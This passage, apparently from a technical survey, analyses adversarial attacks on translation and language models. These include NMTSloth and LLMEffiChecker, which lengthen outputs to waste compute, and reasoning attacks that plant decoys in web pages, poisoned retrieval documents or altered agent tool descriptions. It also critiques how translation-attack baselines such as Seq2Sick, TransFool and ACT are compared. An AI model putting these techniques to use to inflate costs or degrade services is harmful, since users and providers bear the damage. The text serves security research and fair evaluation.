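where $n$ is the number of output steps, $p_i^{\text{eos}}$ is the probability of the end token at step $i$, and $p_i^{o_i}$ is the probability of the token that the model wrote there. The attack tries to lower $f$. A lower end-token probability delays the end of the output. As in the captioning attack NICGSlowDown, lowering the probability of the words already chosen pushes the output onto a different course.

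A token's importance is the sum of the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the numbers in its embedding. This is a strange measure of influence, because positive and negative derivatives cancel. A token with derivatives of 3 and −3 scores 0, while a token with 0.5 and 0.5 scores 1, even though editing the first token could change $f$ much more.

NMTSloth can edit the critical token in three ways. Chen and colleagues illustrate them with a sentence that begins "If you understand this one".

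A character edit inserts one character anywhere in the word, for example changing "understand" to "undaerstand". This word has eleven places for an insertion, so the 62 letters and digits give 682 candidates. The insertion often produces a word missing from the vocabulary, so the attack can't estimate its effect from the gradient and tries every candidate instead.

A token edit replaces the word with another token from the vocabulary, such as "share". To compare possible replacements, the attack computes

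$$I(a\to b)=\sum_j \big(E_j(b)-E_j(a)\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x^j},$$

where $E_j(a)$ is the $j$-th number in the embedding of token $a$ and $x^j$ is the same number for the critical token. This estimates how much $f$ would change if $b$ replaced $a$. Chen and colleagues pick the replacement with the largest $I$. That should raise $f$, which they want to lower, so the printed formula probably has the wrong sign.

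A structure edit also replaces the word, but only with one that the language model BERT predicts and that keeps the sentence's grammatical structure. In the example, the replacement is "know".

The attack then translates all the candidates and keeps the one with the longest output, so the gradient only narrows the search. One edit took between 7 and 39 seconds on average, depending on the translator and the type of edit, and three edits took up to 106 seconds.

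Chen and colleagues describe all these edits as unnoticeable. That is plausible for an extra letter, which looks like a typing error, and for replacing "understand" with "know", but not for token edits such as their own example, "Do Hello know who Rie Miyazawa is?"

### Results on three translators

The attack was tested on 1,000 sentences for each of three public translators. H-NLP has a decoding limit of 512 tokens, while AllenAI's translator and Google's T5 have limits of 200. The paper gives conflicting target languages for H-NLP and T5. The table shows the average percentage increase in decoding steps and in running time on an ordinary processor. An increase of 100% means twice as much, and 2,698% means about 28 times as much.

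| Translator | Edit | Steps, 1 edit | Steps, 2 edits | Steps, 3 edits | Time, 1 edit | Time, 2 edits | Time, 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | Character | 564 | 995 | 1,358 | 765 | 1,488 | 2,016 |
| H-NLP | Token | 2,698 | 3,735 | 3,918 | 3,154 | 4,482 | 4,681 |
| H-NLP | Structure | 142 | 311 | 612 | 147 | 452 | 878 |
| AllenAI | Character | 35 | 75 | 103 | 27 | 46 | 85 |
| AllenAI | Token | 25 | 42 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 68 |
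| AllenAI | Structure | 66 | 109 | 129 | 86 | 139 | 165 |
| T5 | Character | 169 | 198 | 205 | 191 | 225 | 233 |
| T5 | Token | 307 | 329 | 329 | 352 | 377 | 377 |
| T5 | Structure | 78 | 81 | 83 | 86 | 89 | 91 |

On the CPU, energy use rose by about as much as running time. The increases for H-NLP were smaller on a GPU, where editing one token raised running time by 1,954% and energy use by 1,533%.

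The abstract reports that one edit increases running time by 85% to 3,153%. The lower figure matches structure edits on T5. The range leaves out weaker results on AllenAI's translator, where a character edit added only 27% and a token edit 49%. Some of the increase may not be due to the attack's guidance. Output length varies naturally from sentence to sentence, so picking the longest of several hundred translations would give some increase even if the edits were random.

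The success test described earlier allows for this variation. An edited sentence passes only if the extra steps reach $\lambda$ times the mean squared error of ordinary output lengths. On average, 68.9% of NMTSloth's sentences passed with $\lambda=3$. NMTSloth justifies this threshold with the rule that 99.73% of values lie within three standard deviations of the average, but its formula uses the mean squared error, which is a standard deviation squared. If ordinary outputs have a standard deviation of five tokens, three standard deviations are 15 extra tokens, while the formula requires 75. The test is therefore stricter than the paper describes, which makes the success rates more convincing.

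With $\lambda=5$ on H-NLP, character edits succeeded 98% of the time and token edits 76%. Token edits produced a much larger average increase, so they must lengthen the output far more when they succeed.

The attack also worked when the translators used beam search, though its effect was slightly larger when they kept only one partial translation. Chen and colleagues also tested T5 on a Samsung Galaxy S9+ phone. Translating one sentence 300 times used less than 1% of the battery, but inserting a single character into the sentence raised this to 30%. They tested only one sentence this way, so the result may not be typical.

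### Comparison with tests for translation errors

Chen and colleagues compared NMTSloth with four methods for finding wrong translations. SIT replaces words and checks whether the structure of the translation changes. TransRepair also replaces words, but checks whether the rest of the sentence keeps its translation. SynError adds typing errors, such as swapped letters. The researchers re-implemented the fourth method, *Seq2Sick*, from its published description.

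The table gives the average percentage change in decoding steps after one, two and three edits.

| Method | H-NLP | AllenAI | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seq2Sick* | 4 / 6 / 12 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 6 / −6 |
| SynError | 19 / 20 / 20 | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.4 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| SIT | 12 / 6 / 5 | 7 / 4 / 7 | −8 / 1 / 6 |
| TransRepair | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 4 / 8 / 8 |

None of the four baselines lengthened the output much on average, and on H-NLP fewer than 5% of their sentences passed the test with $\lambda=5$. With $\lambda=0$, at least half passed. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the baselines cause some extra computation, but an output of unchanged length also passes at $\lambda=0$.

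They conclude that tests for wrong translations can't find inputs that slow a translator down. This is slightly too strong, because such tests sometimes find them by accident. In *Seq2Sick*'s most extreme case on H-NLP, one edit increased the number of steps by 1,922%. The averages show, though, that a method not designed to find such inputs seldom does.

The comparison doesn't show which search is better, because only NMTSloth selects for length. It also puts *Seq2Sick* at a disadvantage by limiting it to three edits, when its non-overlapping attack on translations needed 3.5 changed words on average. A better control would make random edits, translate the same number of candidates and keep the longest output. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test, but the black-box version of their attack comes close to one.

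### LLMEffiChecker, a version without gradients

In August 2024, Feng and colleagues published LLMEffiChecker, which extends NMTSloth to other text models and to attackers who can't read the model's weights. To find the critical token, the black-box version deletes each input token in turn and measures how much the output length changes. Suppose a model writes 12 tokens for a five-word sentence, and the five deletions give outputs of 12, 11, 14, 5 and 12 tokens. The fourth word is critical because deleting it changes the length by seven tokens, the largest change of the five. A shorter output counts as much as a longer one, since the attack only needs a word that affects the length.

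This is the ranking step of a word-substitution attack, with output length as the score. The character and structure edits work as before. For token edits, the black-box version tries random tokens from the vocabulary instead of using the gradient. It then keeps the candidate that produces the longest output.

These random replacements did about as well as those chosen with gradients. On H-NLP, one edit increased the number of steps by 2,557% without gradients and 2,698% with them. The black-box version did slightly better on T5 (319% versus 307%) and much better on AllenAI's translator (71% versus 25%). Most of NMTSloth's success with token edits therefore seems to come from trying candidates and measuring the length of the outputs they produce. However, Feng and colleagues don't say how many random tokens they tried, so the black-box version may have had more attempts.

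Their ablation also gives mixed support for the gradient search. They removed the term in $f$ that lowers the probability of the words already chosen. Without it, the increase in GPU time from one token edit on H-NLP fell from 1,954% to 1,058%, but character edits on AllenAI's translator worked better, with an increase of 39% instead of 22%.

The black-box version took 16.74% less time than the white-box version because it doesn't compute gradients. However, it needs many queries, one for each token it deletes and another for each candidate. A company could notice so many near-identical requests, although an attacker can reuse a sentence once the search has found it.

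### Results on nine models

Feng and colleagues tested six translators, two models that complete sentences and one that writes computer code. The table gives the average percentage increase in decoding steps after one edit. Each group of three numbers gives the results for character, token and structure edits. The last column gives the best result from the same four error-finding methods.

| Model | Task | Decoding limit | White-box | Black-box | Best error-finding method |
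|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-NLP | Translation | 512 | 564 / 2,698 / 142 | 908 / 2,557 / 200 | 19 |
| AllenAI | Translation | 200 | 35 / 25 / 66 | 32 / 71 / 66 | 7 |
| T5 | Translation | 200 | 169 / 307 / 78 | 232 / 319 / 252 | 7 |
| U-DL | Translation | 200 | 258 / 604 / 407 | 489 / 503 / 467 | 17 |
| FairSeq | Translation | 200 | 23 / 34 / 19 | 33 / 42 / 19 | 1 |
| MarianMT | Translation | 512 | 54 / 232 / 43 | 66 / 223 / 42 | 3 |
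| Flan-T5 | Sentence completion | 300 | 328 / 1,210 / 555 | 422 / 1,242 / 572 | 88 |
| LaMini-GPT | Sentence completion | 200 | 323 / 369 / 347 | 141 / 242 / 192 | 154 |
| CodeGen | Code | 200 | 110 / 182 / 176 | 148 / 118 / 152 | 78 |

Some models slowed down far more than others. One edit increased the running time of FairSeq, Facebook's English–German translator, by 12% to 33% on a CPU, far below the average increases of 325% to 3,244% reported in the abstract. A high decoding limit doesn't by itself make a model easy to attack. MarianMT has the same limit as H-NLP, but its output grew much less.

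Feng and colleagues' results for the last three models contradict the claim, which they repeat, that methods designed to find errors don't affect efficiency. On LaMini-GPT, SIT, one such method, increased the number of steps by 154%, more than the black-box character edits did. A likely reason is that an unfinished sentence can continue in many ways, so almost any edit might change the output's length, whereas a translation has to match its source.

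Attacks on the decoder-only models LaMini-GPT and CodeGen increased running time much more than step counts. One white-box token edit increased LaMini-GPT's steps by 369% and its running time by 2,539%. Feng and colleagues mention that such models return the prompt as part of the output, so the step counts probably include the prompt. For example, if a 40-token prompt normally gets a five-token continuation, the total is 45 tokens. An attack that raises the total to 200 increases this count by 344%, but the model writes 160 new tokens instead of five, or 32 times as many.

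More edits usually led to longer outputs, but the black-box token edits on T5 increased the number of steps by 319% with one edit, 294% with two and 258% with three. The search apparently continued from edits that had made the output shorter, since a search that kept its best sentence so far could not get worse with more edits.

The attacks also worked when the models chose tokens partly at random, and worked slightly better with less randomness. Although the attack's name includes "LLM", the tested versions of LaMini-GPT and CodeGen have 124 million and 350 million parameters, far fewer than the models behind current chatbots.

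### Prompts written from scratch

NMTSloth and LLMEffiChecker start from an ordinary text and change very little of it. An attacker with an account on a chatbot service can instead write the whole prompt. If such a prompt makes a chatbot write 10,000 tokens, that isn't evidence that a typing error in someone's question could do the same.

Freely written prompts also bring back the problem of invalid successes, because a user can ask a chatbot for a long story and get one. An attack on a chatbot is therefore interesting mainly if it does better than asking for a long answer, or if it gets a long answer to a request that looks short and harmless.

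*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such attacks. Engorgio, the one most like NMTSloth, optimises a prompt to suppress the end token of an open language model. With white-box access, it made outputs roughly 2 to 13 times as long as normal, and they typically reached over 90% of the decoding limit. Finding one prompt for LLaMA-7B took about 165 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor, and the attacker can reuse it. Prompts found on one model also worked on its fine-tuned versions, but those outputs were only about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long as normal.

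LoopLLM optimises the prompt to start a repetition loop instead. Gu and colleagues explain that attacks that delay the end token lose control over it as the output grows, while a loop sustains itself. This is consistent with the loops that Wang and colleagues observed. LoopLLM reached over 90% of the output length limit, compared with about 20% for attacks that delay the end token.

That 20% is hard to reconcile with Engorgio's 90%, though the two results may come from different models or different token limits. An output of 1,800 tokens is 90% of a 2,000-token limit but only 20% of a 9,000-token limit, so a percentage of the limit is hard to interpret unless the study also gives the limit.

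LoopLLM can also optimise a prompt on several open models at once, which made its prompts roughly 40% more transferable to commercial models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. AutoDoS works without access to any model's weights, and Gu and colleagues cite an increase in response time of more than 250 times. That figure isn't comparable with Engorgio's, which counts tokens.

Companies process many requests together on shared hardware, and an attack called Fill and Squeeze targets the scheduler and shared memory directly. Gu and colleagues report that this had more impact than longer outputs alone, so lengthening outputs may not be the most effective way to overload a service. The attack made users wait up to 20 to 280 times as long for the first token of an answer.

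### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This gives an attacker a new way to increase computation, because the extra tokens can appear in the reasoning while the answer stays short and correct.

ReasoningBomb is a black-box attack that uses short prompts to trigger very long reasoning. Gu and colleagues report an average of 18,759 tokens per response, 6 to 7 times as many as for ordinary queries. ThinkTrap also works through a company's interface, without access to the model itself. It pushes the model into a nearly endless chain of thought, using 50 to 100 times as many tokens as a standard request.

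ExtendAttack replaces some characters in a harmless question with number codes, which the model has to decode before it can answer. On OpenAI's o3, the attack made responses more than 2.5 times as long while preserving accuracy. Unlike a one-character typo, the codes would be immediately obvious to a reader.

In OverThink, the attacker plants unrelated decoy problems that require reasoning in public content, such as a web page, that an application will give to the model. The user, not the attacker, writes the question, and the model answers it correctly after working on the decoys. Decoys written without knowledge of the surrounding text made the model use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens, and decoys adapted to that text made it use up to 7.8 times as many.

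RA-ICA plants documents in the collection that a model searches for information. It raised token use by up to 13.1 times and succeeded more than 90% of the time without damaging the answers. Both attacks work only if the application retrieves the attacker's text, but the attacker never has to send a request, and the user or the company pays for the extra tokens.

With AI agents, the attacker can leave each response fairly short. *Beyond Max Tokens*, another attack in the survey, changes the descriptions of an agent's tools so that the agent calls them repeatedly. The chains of calls exceeded 60,000 tokens and raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times, while the agent still completed its task.

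The commercial models named here date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may respond differently. The basic weakness remains, however, because when a model sets its own reasoning length, the input can influence how much computation it uses.

### How to read growth factors

The figures for large language models range from about 1.5 times to more than 600 times, but they don't rank the attacks by strength. When an attack reaches the decoding limit, its growth factor is simply

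$$\text{growth factor}=\frac{\text{decoding limit}}{\text{normal output length}}.$$

Gu and colleagues therefore describe the factor as largely a property of the system's settings.

For example, the largest increase Feng and colleagues report for H-NLP is 12,700%, or 128 times the normal length, which corresponds to a four-token translation growing to the limit of 512 tokens. The same translation could have grown at most 50-fold with a limit of 200 tokens, and a normal translation of 20 tokens could have grown at most 25.6-fold with the original limit.

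The largest increase for U-DL, 4,900%, is a factor of 50, exactly what an output growing from four tokens to a limit of 200 would give. This is much lower than H-NLP's largest increase, but in both cases the output probably reached the length limit. The limit a paper states may not always be the one that applied. For example, T5's highest increases, 1,817% and 945%, fit outputs of 6 and 11 tokens that grew to 115 tokens, although the listed limit is 200.

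An average factor can also exaggerate the overall growth, because a few very short sentences can raise the average a great deal. If a four-token translation and a 40-token translation both grow to 512 tokens, their factors are 128 and 12.8, which average about 70. The total output grows only about 23 times, from 44 tokens to 1,024.

Some published ratios don't measure growth in output length. ReasoningBomb's most striking figure, 286.7, is the ratio of output length to the length of the attacker's prompt, as Gu and colleagues point out. An ordinary short question to a reasoning model can also have a high ratio.

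A small factor can still mean a lot of extra computation. The record-breaking sentence on H-NLP added 508 tokens to a four-token translation, making it 128 times as long. ReasoningBomb lengthens responses by a factor of only 6 to 7, but that adds about 16,000 tokens per response, because reasoning models already write thousands of tokens for an ordinary question.

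## Use as baselines in attack studies

An attack's success rate means little on its own. If a new attack halves the BLEU score of 60% of translations, the attack may be strong, the translation model may be fragile, or the sentences may be easy to break. Researchers therefore run an older attack, the baseline, on the same sentences and model. Any difference in the results should then come from the attacks, provided that both were designed for the same goal.

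*Seq2Sick* became a common baseline largely because it was early and Cheng and colleagues released their code. They call it the first attack on sequence-to-sequence models, although their table of earlier work lists two attacks on models with sequential output. Alternatives were harder to get. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023) compare *TransFool* with an adapted *Seq2Sick* and note that two earlier papers with white-box attacks on translation quality had no public code.

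### Changing the goal of *Seq2Sick*

Studies that report results for "Seq2Sick" have run different attacks under that name. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' keyword study used it for its original purpose, inserting a keyword. Chen and colleagues ran it for non-overlapping output and then measured the output's length, and Wu and colleagues reversed its keyword loss to remove a word. The TransFool study adapted it to lower translation quality. A follow-up study used that version and counted how often the translation of a film review changed from negative to positive, which the attack was not designed to cause.

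An attack can look far weaker than it is when it is evaluated on a goal it wasn't designed for. Zogaj and colleagues trained the same language model in the same way with different rewards. One version learned to lower the score of Sentinel, a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. Its texts got the lowest Sentinel score of all the versions (−2.01, compared with −1.56 for the original texts). But their translations scored 0.66 on COMET, an automatic quality measure, slightly better than the 0.63 for the originals. The versions trained on COMET lowered that score to between 0.48 and 0.52. Anyone who saw only the COMET scores might conclude that the first version's training had failed, even though it had learned to lower Sentinel scores as intended.

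### The version in TextAttack

Researchers can use the TextAttack library's version of *Seq2Sick* instead of the original code. *TextAttack* (2020), the paper that introduced the library, divides every attack into four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way of proposing changes and a search method. The library's version of *Seq2Sick* differs from the original in all four.

| Part | Cheng and colleagues | TextAttack |
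|---|---|---|
| Goal | Non-overlapping output or keywords, using a loss on the logits | Non-overlapping output only, comparing the words of the two outputs |
| Constraints | Penalties on the number and size of changes | An edit distance of at most 30, no changes to stop words, no word changed twice |
| Proposed words | The nearest word in the model's own embeddings | Up to 50 neighbours in separate embeddings tuned to bring synonyms together |
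| Search | Gradient steps on all words at once | Greedy, starting with the most influential word |

A comment in TextAttack's code calls it a "greedy re-implementation". The library's documentation, *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use*, mentions plans to make it white-box, like the original.

A study that uses this version has therefore tested a greedy search, the kind Cheng and colleagues wanted to replace. They criticise earlier attacks for searching greedily, because the number of options grows quickly with the length of the input. If the library's version fails on a translator, the original might still succeed. The library's version might also succeed where the original fails, since greedy search checks the real output after every change.

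The limit on edit distance also restricts changes to long sentences more than to short ones. It counts single-character edits, and "A child is splashing in the water." has only 34 characters, so the attack could replace nearly all of it. In a 30-word news sentence, the same limit allows only a few replacements.

### What a fair comparison needs

As the comparison of NMTSloth with *Seq2Sick* showed, both searches need the same goal, success test, limit on edits and access to the target's gradients.

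A search over subword tokens can produce strings that a search over whole words can't. The translation model also tokenises the submitted text again and may split it differently, so an attack that worked during the search can fail. A fair study scores attacks after this second tokenisation.

An attack has another chance to stop on a success each time it checks the translator's output. Suppose every sentence an attack tries has an independent 5% chance of success. An attack that checks one sentence succeeds 5% of the time, and one that checks 27 succeeds about 75% of the time, even though both search equally well.

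Finally, averages over successes alone, like the similarity scores in the keyword study, are computed on different sentences for each attack. Averaging over all inputs fixes this, but then a failed attack that leaves the sentence unchanged gets a perfect similarity score. A better measure is the share of all inputs on which the attack succeeds and similarity stays above a fixed threshold.

### TransFool

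TransFool is a white-box attack that tries to ruin a translation while keeping the source sentence fluent and close to the original. It minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}+20\,L_{\text{sim}}+1.8\,L_{\text{LM}},\qquad L_{\text{adv}}=\frac1l\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log p(y_i\mid x',\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_l$ is a human translation of the original sentence and $x'$ is the altered sentence. Lowering $L_{\text{adv}}$ makes the human translation less probable. The similarity penalty $L_{\text{sim}}$ and the projection through GPT-2's embeddings are the same as in the keyword attack described earlier, and $L_{\text{LM}}$ is GPT-2's own loss, which is high when the sentence reads badly.

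Unlike a hinge loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$ has no floor, but a separate stopping rule limits the problems this can cause. The search translates each new sentence it reaches and stops if the BLEU score has fallen to 40% of its original value. Sadrizadeh and colleagues count an attack as successful when the score falls below 50%.

They attacked Marian translators and mBART50, a multilingual transformer, using about 3,000 English sentences each for French and German and 2,000 for Chinese. One baseline was kNN, an attack from *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that replaces some words with their neighbours in the translator's embedding space. The other was *Seq2Sick*, "adapted" to lower translation quality. The description of the experiments doesn't specify the adapted version's loss or stopping rule.

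Each group of three numbers in the table gives the results for TransFool, kNN and *Seq2Sick*, in that order. All are computed over every attacked sentence, whether or not the attack succeeded.

| Translator | Success rate (%) | Fall in BLEU (%) | Similarity to original | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian, French | 69.4 / 36.5 / 27.0 | 57 / 36 / 21 | 0.85 / 0.82 / 0.75 | 182 / 390 / 175 |
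| Marian, German | 69.5 / 39.2 / 35.6 | 65 / 40 / 31 | 0.84 / 0.82 / 0.67 | 166 / 442 / 290 |
| Marian, Chinese | 73.8 / 31.1 / 28.8 | 74 / 33 / 26 | 0.88 / 0.86 / 0.73 | 102 / 180 / 162 |
| mBART50, French | 60.7 / 30.8 / 25.5 | 53 / 29 / 19 | 0.84 / 0.85 / 0.75 | 121 / 336 / 152 |
| mBART50, German | 62.9 / 36.0 / 35.6 | 61 / 39 / 31 | 0.83 / 0.86 / 0.66 | 135 / 375 / 266 |
| mBART50, Chinese | 57.5 / 27.3 / 24.3 | 67 / 32 / 31 | 0.90 / 0.90 / 0.78 | 75 / 160 / 105 |

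TransFool succeeded most often on all six translators. *Seq2Sick*'s average similarity scores are inflated because they include failed attacks. On Marian's French translator, the sentences it altered had an average similarity of 0.75 to the originals, but only 0.56 when the attack succeeded, so the failed attacks must have averaged about 0.82. TransFool's average barely changed, from 0.85 over all sentences to 0.83 over successes.

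At a similarity of 0.56, the altered sentence often means something else, so a fall in BLEU may not reflect translation errors. In one printed example, *Seq2Sick* turned a sentence about Oregon recruiting drivers into nonsense beginning "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments". The French output translates this almost word for word. (The misspelling "chooseing" arises because the attack swaps tokens, which can be pieces of words.) So even the adapted *Seq2Sick*'s low success rates probably include many invalid successes.

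There is better evidence that TransFool causes real errors. In the same example, TransFool replaced only "Oregon" with "Quebec", and the translation model left out "the most eager". The researchers also showed people TransFool's altered sentences with two French translations, one from the model and one that a human had written for the original sentence. People rated the human translation higher, even though the original sentence was slightly different. The researchers didn't run this survey for the baselines because the baselines' altered sentences were not fluent enough to judge.

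The white-box comparison meets several of the conditions for fairness. All three attacks had full access to the translator, and the researchers scored every sentence after retokenising it. TransFool also had a higher success rate than both baselines across a range of thresholds for similarity and for added grammatical errors, which is the strongest support for the researchers' conclusion.

However, TransFool checked the translations of 27 sentences on average, using the same measure that defines success. If the adapted *Seq2Sick* only returned its final sentence, it may have missed an earlier one that succeeded. The researchers also chose TransFool's settings using 1,000 of the French test sentences, and they describe no such tuning for *Seq2Sick*. Tuning on test sentences probably didn't inflate TransFool's results by much, because the same settings worked about as well for German and Chinese.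 But better settings might have helped *Seq2Sick*.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues call the language model's embeddings the main difference between TransFool and *Seq2Sick*, and attribute TransFool's better similarity and perplexity to them. They also ran TransFool with the translator's embeddings, adjusting its settings so that it succeeded about as often as before. This version succeeded on 68.3% of sentences, compared with 27.0% for *Seq2Sick*, but similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78. The results suggest that the language model's embeddings keep the sentence closer to the original, and that the higher success rate comes from something else, such as the loss, the stopping rule or the tuning. TransFool with the translator's embeddings is also a better baseline than *Seq2Sick*, because it differs from TransFool in one component and little else.

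The study's black-box comparison is less even. TransFool took its gradients from Marian but checked each new sentence on the target, mBART50, and succeeded on 70.2% of French translations. The two baselines attacked only Marian here, and the researchers then tested the resulting sentences on mBART50. *Seq2Sick* did about as well this way (26.0%) as when it attacked mBART50 directly (25.5%). The two translators may share weaknesses, but invalid successes would produce the same result, because a nonsensical sentence gets a low BLEU score from any translator.

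WSLS, a fourth attack that replaces words, did query the target. It succeeded on 56.2% of the French translations but needed 1,423 queries per sentence, compared with 27 for TransFool, and took 1,905 seconds instead of 43. TransFool still outperformed this baseline, even though the extra queries gave WSLS far more chances to succeed.

### ACT

*A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) introduces ACT, an attack that tries to change the class of the translation, for example from a negative review to a positive one, while preserving the meaning of the source. ACT targets the class rather than the BLEU score because a translation can lose half its BLEU score without misleading the reader. In one example, the attack changed "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" to "unflinchingly bleak and upsetting", and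 the French translation came out as something like "light and moving, endless".

ACT changes the goal of TextFooler or of BAE, a similar attack that gets its replacement words from a language model. It needs no gradients, only the translations and a classifier's scores for them. An altered sentence succeeds if the BLEU overlap between the old and new translations is below 0.4 and the classifier's logit for a wrong class exceeds the original class's logit by more than 2. With two classes, that gap means a probability above 88% for the wrong one. The BLEU condition is meant to ensure that the attack has fooled the translator and not just the classifier.

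ACT was compared with kNN, TransFool and the quality-lowering version of *Seq2Sick*. A second classifier, which ACT did not use during the attack, determined whether the class had changed. The table gives success rates against Marian translators on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and MR, and on AG's News, a dataset with four topics.

| Data and language | kNN | *Seq2Sick* | TransFool | ACT with TextFooler | ACT with BAE |
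|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, French | 9.0% | 2.1% | 10.2% | 40.2% | 38.1% |
| SST-2, German | 12.1% | 2.7% | 12.4% | 40.8% | 31.6% |
| MR, French | 8.8% | 3.8% | 10.6% | 36.4% | 31.6% |
| MR, German | 13.0% | 3.0% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 21.0% |
| AG's News, French | 2.0% | not reported | 3.3% | 22.8% | 7.6% |
| AG's News, German | 2.7% | not reported | 3.4% | 18.4% | 7.2% |

Sadrizadeh and colleagues left *Seq2Sick* out of the news results because it was not successful there. Their results support the claim that attacks on translation quality rarely change the class. They don't show that ACT has a better search, because the baselines had no access to a classifier and were not designed to change the class. However, the baselines could use the translator's gradients, which were unavailable to ACT.

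ACT's own ablation gives a fairer comparison. On the French SST-2 translations, TextFooler succeeded 28.1% of the time when its goal was simply to change the classifier's label, nearly three times TransFool's rate. Adding ACT's new, stricter tests raised the rate to 40.2%. An existing search with a suitable goal therefore accounts for more than half of ACT's lead over TransFool.

The study also uses averages over successes to argue that ACT changes translations more than the baselines do. For *Seq2Sick*, these averages hide how little the attack did. When it attacked mBART50 on the MR reviews, the old and new French translations had an average BLEU overlap of 93.7 out of 100, so most translations hardly changed. The main comparison for mBART50 gives an overlap of 43.5, but this covers only the successes, which at a rate of 1.96% are at most 20 of the 1,000 reviews.

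An overlap of 93.7 also raises doubts about the adapted *Seq2Sick* baseline, which was supposed to lower translation quality here but left most translations nearly unchanged. Cheng and colleagues' original attack changed every position in most translations by an older model. Transformers may be harder to attack, but the adapted baseline may also have poor settings for short reviews.

On French SST-2, only the TextFooler version of ACT changed the translation more than TransFool and *Seq2Sick* did. Its successful attacks had an overlap of 29.7, compared with 44.9 for TransFool, 41.8 for *Seq2Sick* and 45.7 for the BAE version of ACT. A low overlap is partly built into ACT's results, because it is one of the attack's two tests.

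Some of ACT's successes are invalid because the English source changed class too. In the attack on French SST-2 translations, only 72% of the altered sources kept their original class, according to an English sentiment classifier. When the researchers required the source to keep its class, the success rate fell from 40.2% to 33.9%, which is a better estimate of how often ACT makes the translator reverse the sentiment. They didn't add this requirement for the baselines, so the baselines' success rates may also be too high.

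The attack may also have fooled both classifiers. French speakers judged the sentiment of 80 successful translations, and the researchers report that these judgments agreed with the dataset's labels 71.3% of the time. They probably meant agreement with the classifier, because they conclude that most translations had changed class. Agreement with the dataset's labels would mean that most had kept their original sentiment and the attack had failed. If so, the French speakers still disagreed with the classifier about more than a quarter of the successes.

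### Baselines in 2026

Two attack studies from 2026 compare their methods with ordinary rewriting instead of *Seq2Sick*. Kalikman and colleagues cite Sadrizadeh and colleagues' work only as background and use two baselines, paraphrases of the original texts and hard texts that a language model wrote from scratch. Across three translators and five languages, xCOMET scores averaged 0.93 for the original texts, 0.88 for the paraphrases, 0.86 for the texts written from scratch and 0.82 for their stronger attack.

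The paraphrases are a useful control that the older studies lacked. Paraphrasing alone accounts for almost half of the fall in quality, so rewriting a text can make it harder to translate without any gradient search. But neither baseline shows whether this attack's search is better than *Seq2Sick*'s, because a fair comparison would require giving *Seq2Sick* the same difficulty estimate to minimise.

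Zogaj and colleagues compared their trained model with the same model before training, giving both the same instruction to make the text harder to translate. The untrained model failed, as its texts scored 0.64 on COMET, about the same as the originals (0.63). Texts from the best trained version scored 0.48, a difference that must come from the training. However, the training rewarded low COMET scores, so some of the gap may reflect skill at lowering this particular score.

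## Effects compared with those of word-substitution attacks

Keyword, length and word-substitution attacks define success differently, so comparing their effects requires one measure that applies to all of them. Michel, Li and colleagues propose one in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, where they argue that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source while destroying the meaning of the translation. If an attack changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", the translator is right to change the translation too.

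### Damage weighed against lost meaning

Let $x$ be the source sentence and $\hat x$ the altered one. Let $y$ be a human translation of $x$, and let $y_M$ and $\hat y_M$ be the model's translations of $x$ and $\hat x$. With a similarity score $s$ between 0 and 1, the damage to the translation is

$$d=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat y_M)}{s(y,y_M)}\right\},$$

and the attack's overall score is

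$$S=s(x,\hat x)+d .$$

The attack succeeds if $S>1$, or equivalently if $d>1-s(x,\hat x)$, which means the translation loses more meaning than the source does.

In one of Michel and colleagues' examples, the attack misspelled three words of a French sentence about filing lawsuits, swapping letters in two of them and repeating the last letter of the third. The altered sentence had a similarity of 0.81 to the original, a loss of 0.19. The English translation was reduced to ".. de plus.", a loss of 0.84. The attack was a clear success, with a score of $0.81+0.84=1.65$.

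The example of a failure is less convincing. Letter swaps in "C'était en Juillet 1969." left a source similarity of 0.54 and changed the translation from "This was in July 1969." to "This is. in 1969." The month has disappeared, but the damage score is 0 because the new output matches the opening words of the human translation, "This is", and this offsets the missing month. The score can therefore miss real errors in short sentences.

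The formula works with any similarity score, so Michel and colleagues checked three against human judgement. People rated 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning, or nonsense) to 5 (same meaning and well written). Two people rated each pair, and a third settled disagreements. chrF, which compares runs of characters, correlated best with the ratings, at 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU, and 0.44 and 0.48 for METEOR, which also recognises synonyms and different forms of a word. These correlations are moderate at best, so $S$ is more useful for comparing averages over many sentences than for judging a single sentence.

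Michel and colleagues then compared three attacks that use the same loss function and gradient search and replace three words per sentence. The attacks differ only in the replacements they allow. The unconstrained attack allows any word, kNN allows only the original word's ten nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and CharSwap allows only misspellings of the original word. The table gives their results for French–English translators that read whole words, with scores divided by 100. $S$ is the sum of the two averages.

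| Attack | LSTM: source similarity | LSTM: damage | LSTM: $S$ | Transformer: source similarity | Transformer: damage | Transformer: $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| kNN | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| CharSwap | 0.87 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 1.09 |

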